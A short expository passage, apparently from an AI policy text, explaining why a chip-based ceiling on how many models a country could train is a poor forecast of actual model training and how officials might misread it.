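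The ceiling is a poor forecast of how many models a country will train. It rises in proportion to the number of chips, even if the new ones go to a data center with no customers, and it stays the same when a developer finds a way to skip half its experiments. An official who reads "1,500 models a year" as a prediction will overestimate how many models are coming. An official who sees only a handful of models and concludes that the country has chips to spare may also be wrong, because the companies building those models may be waiting for more chips.
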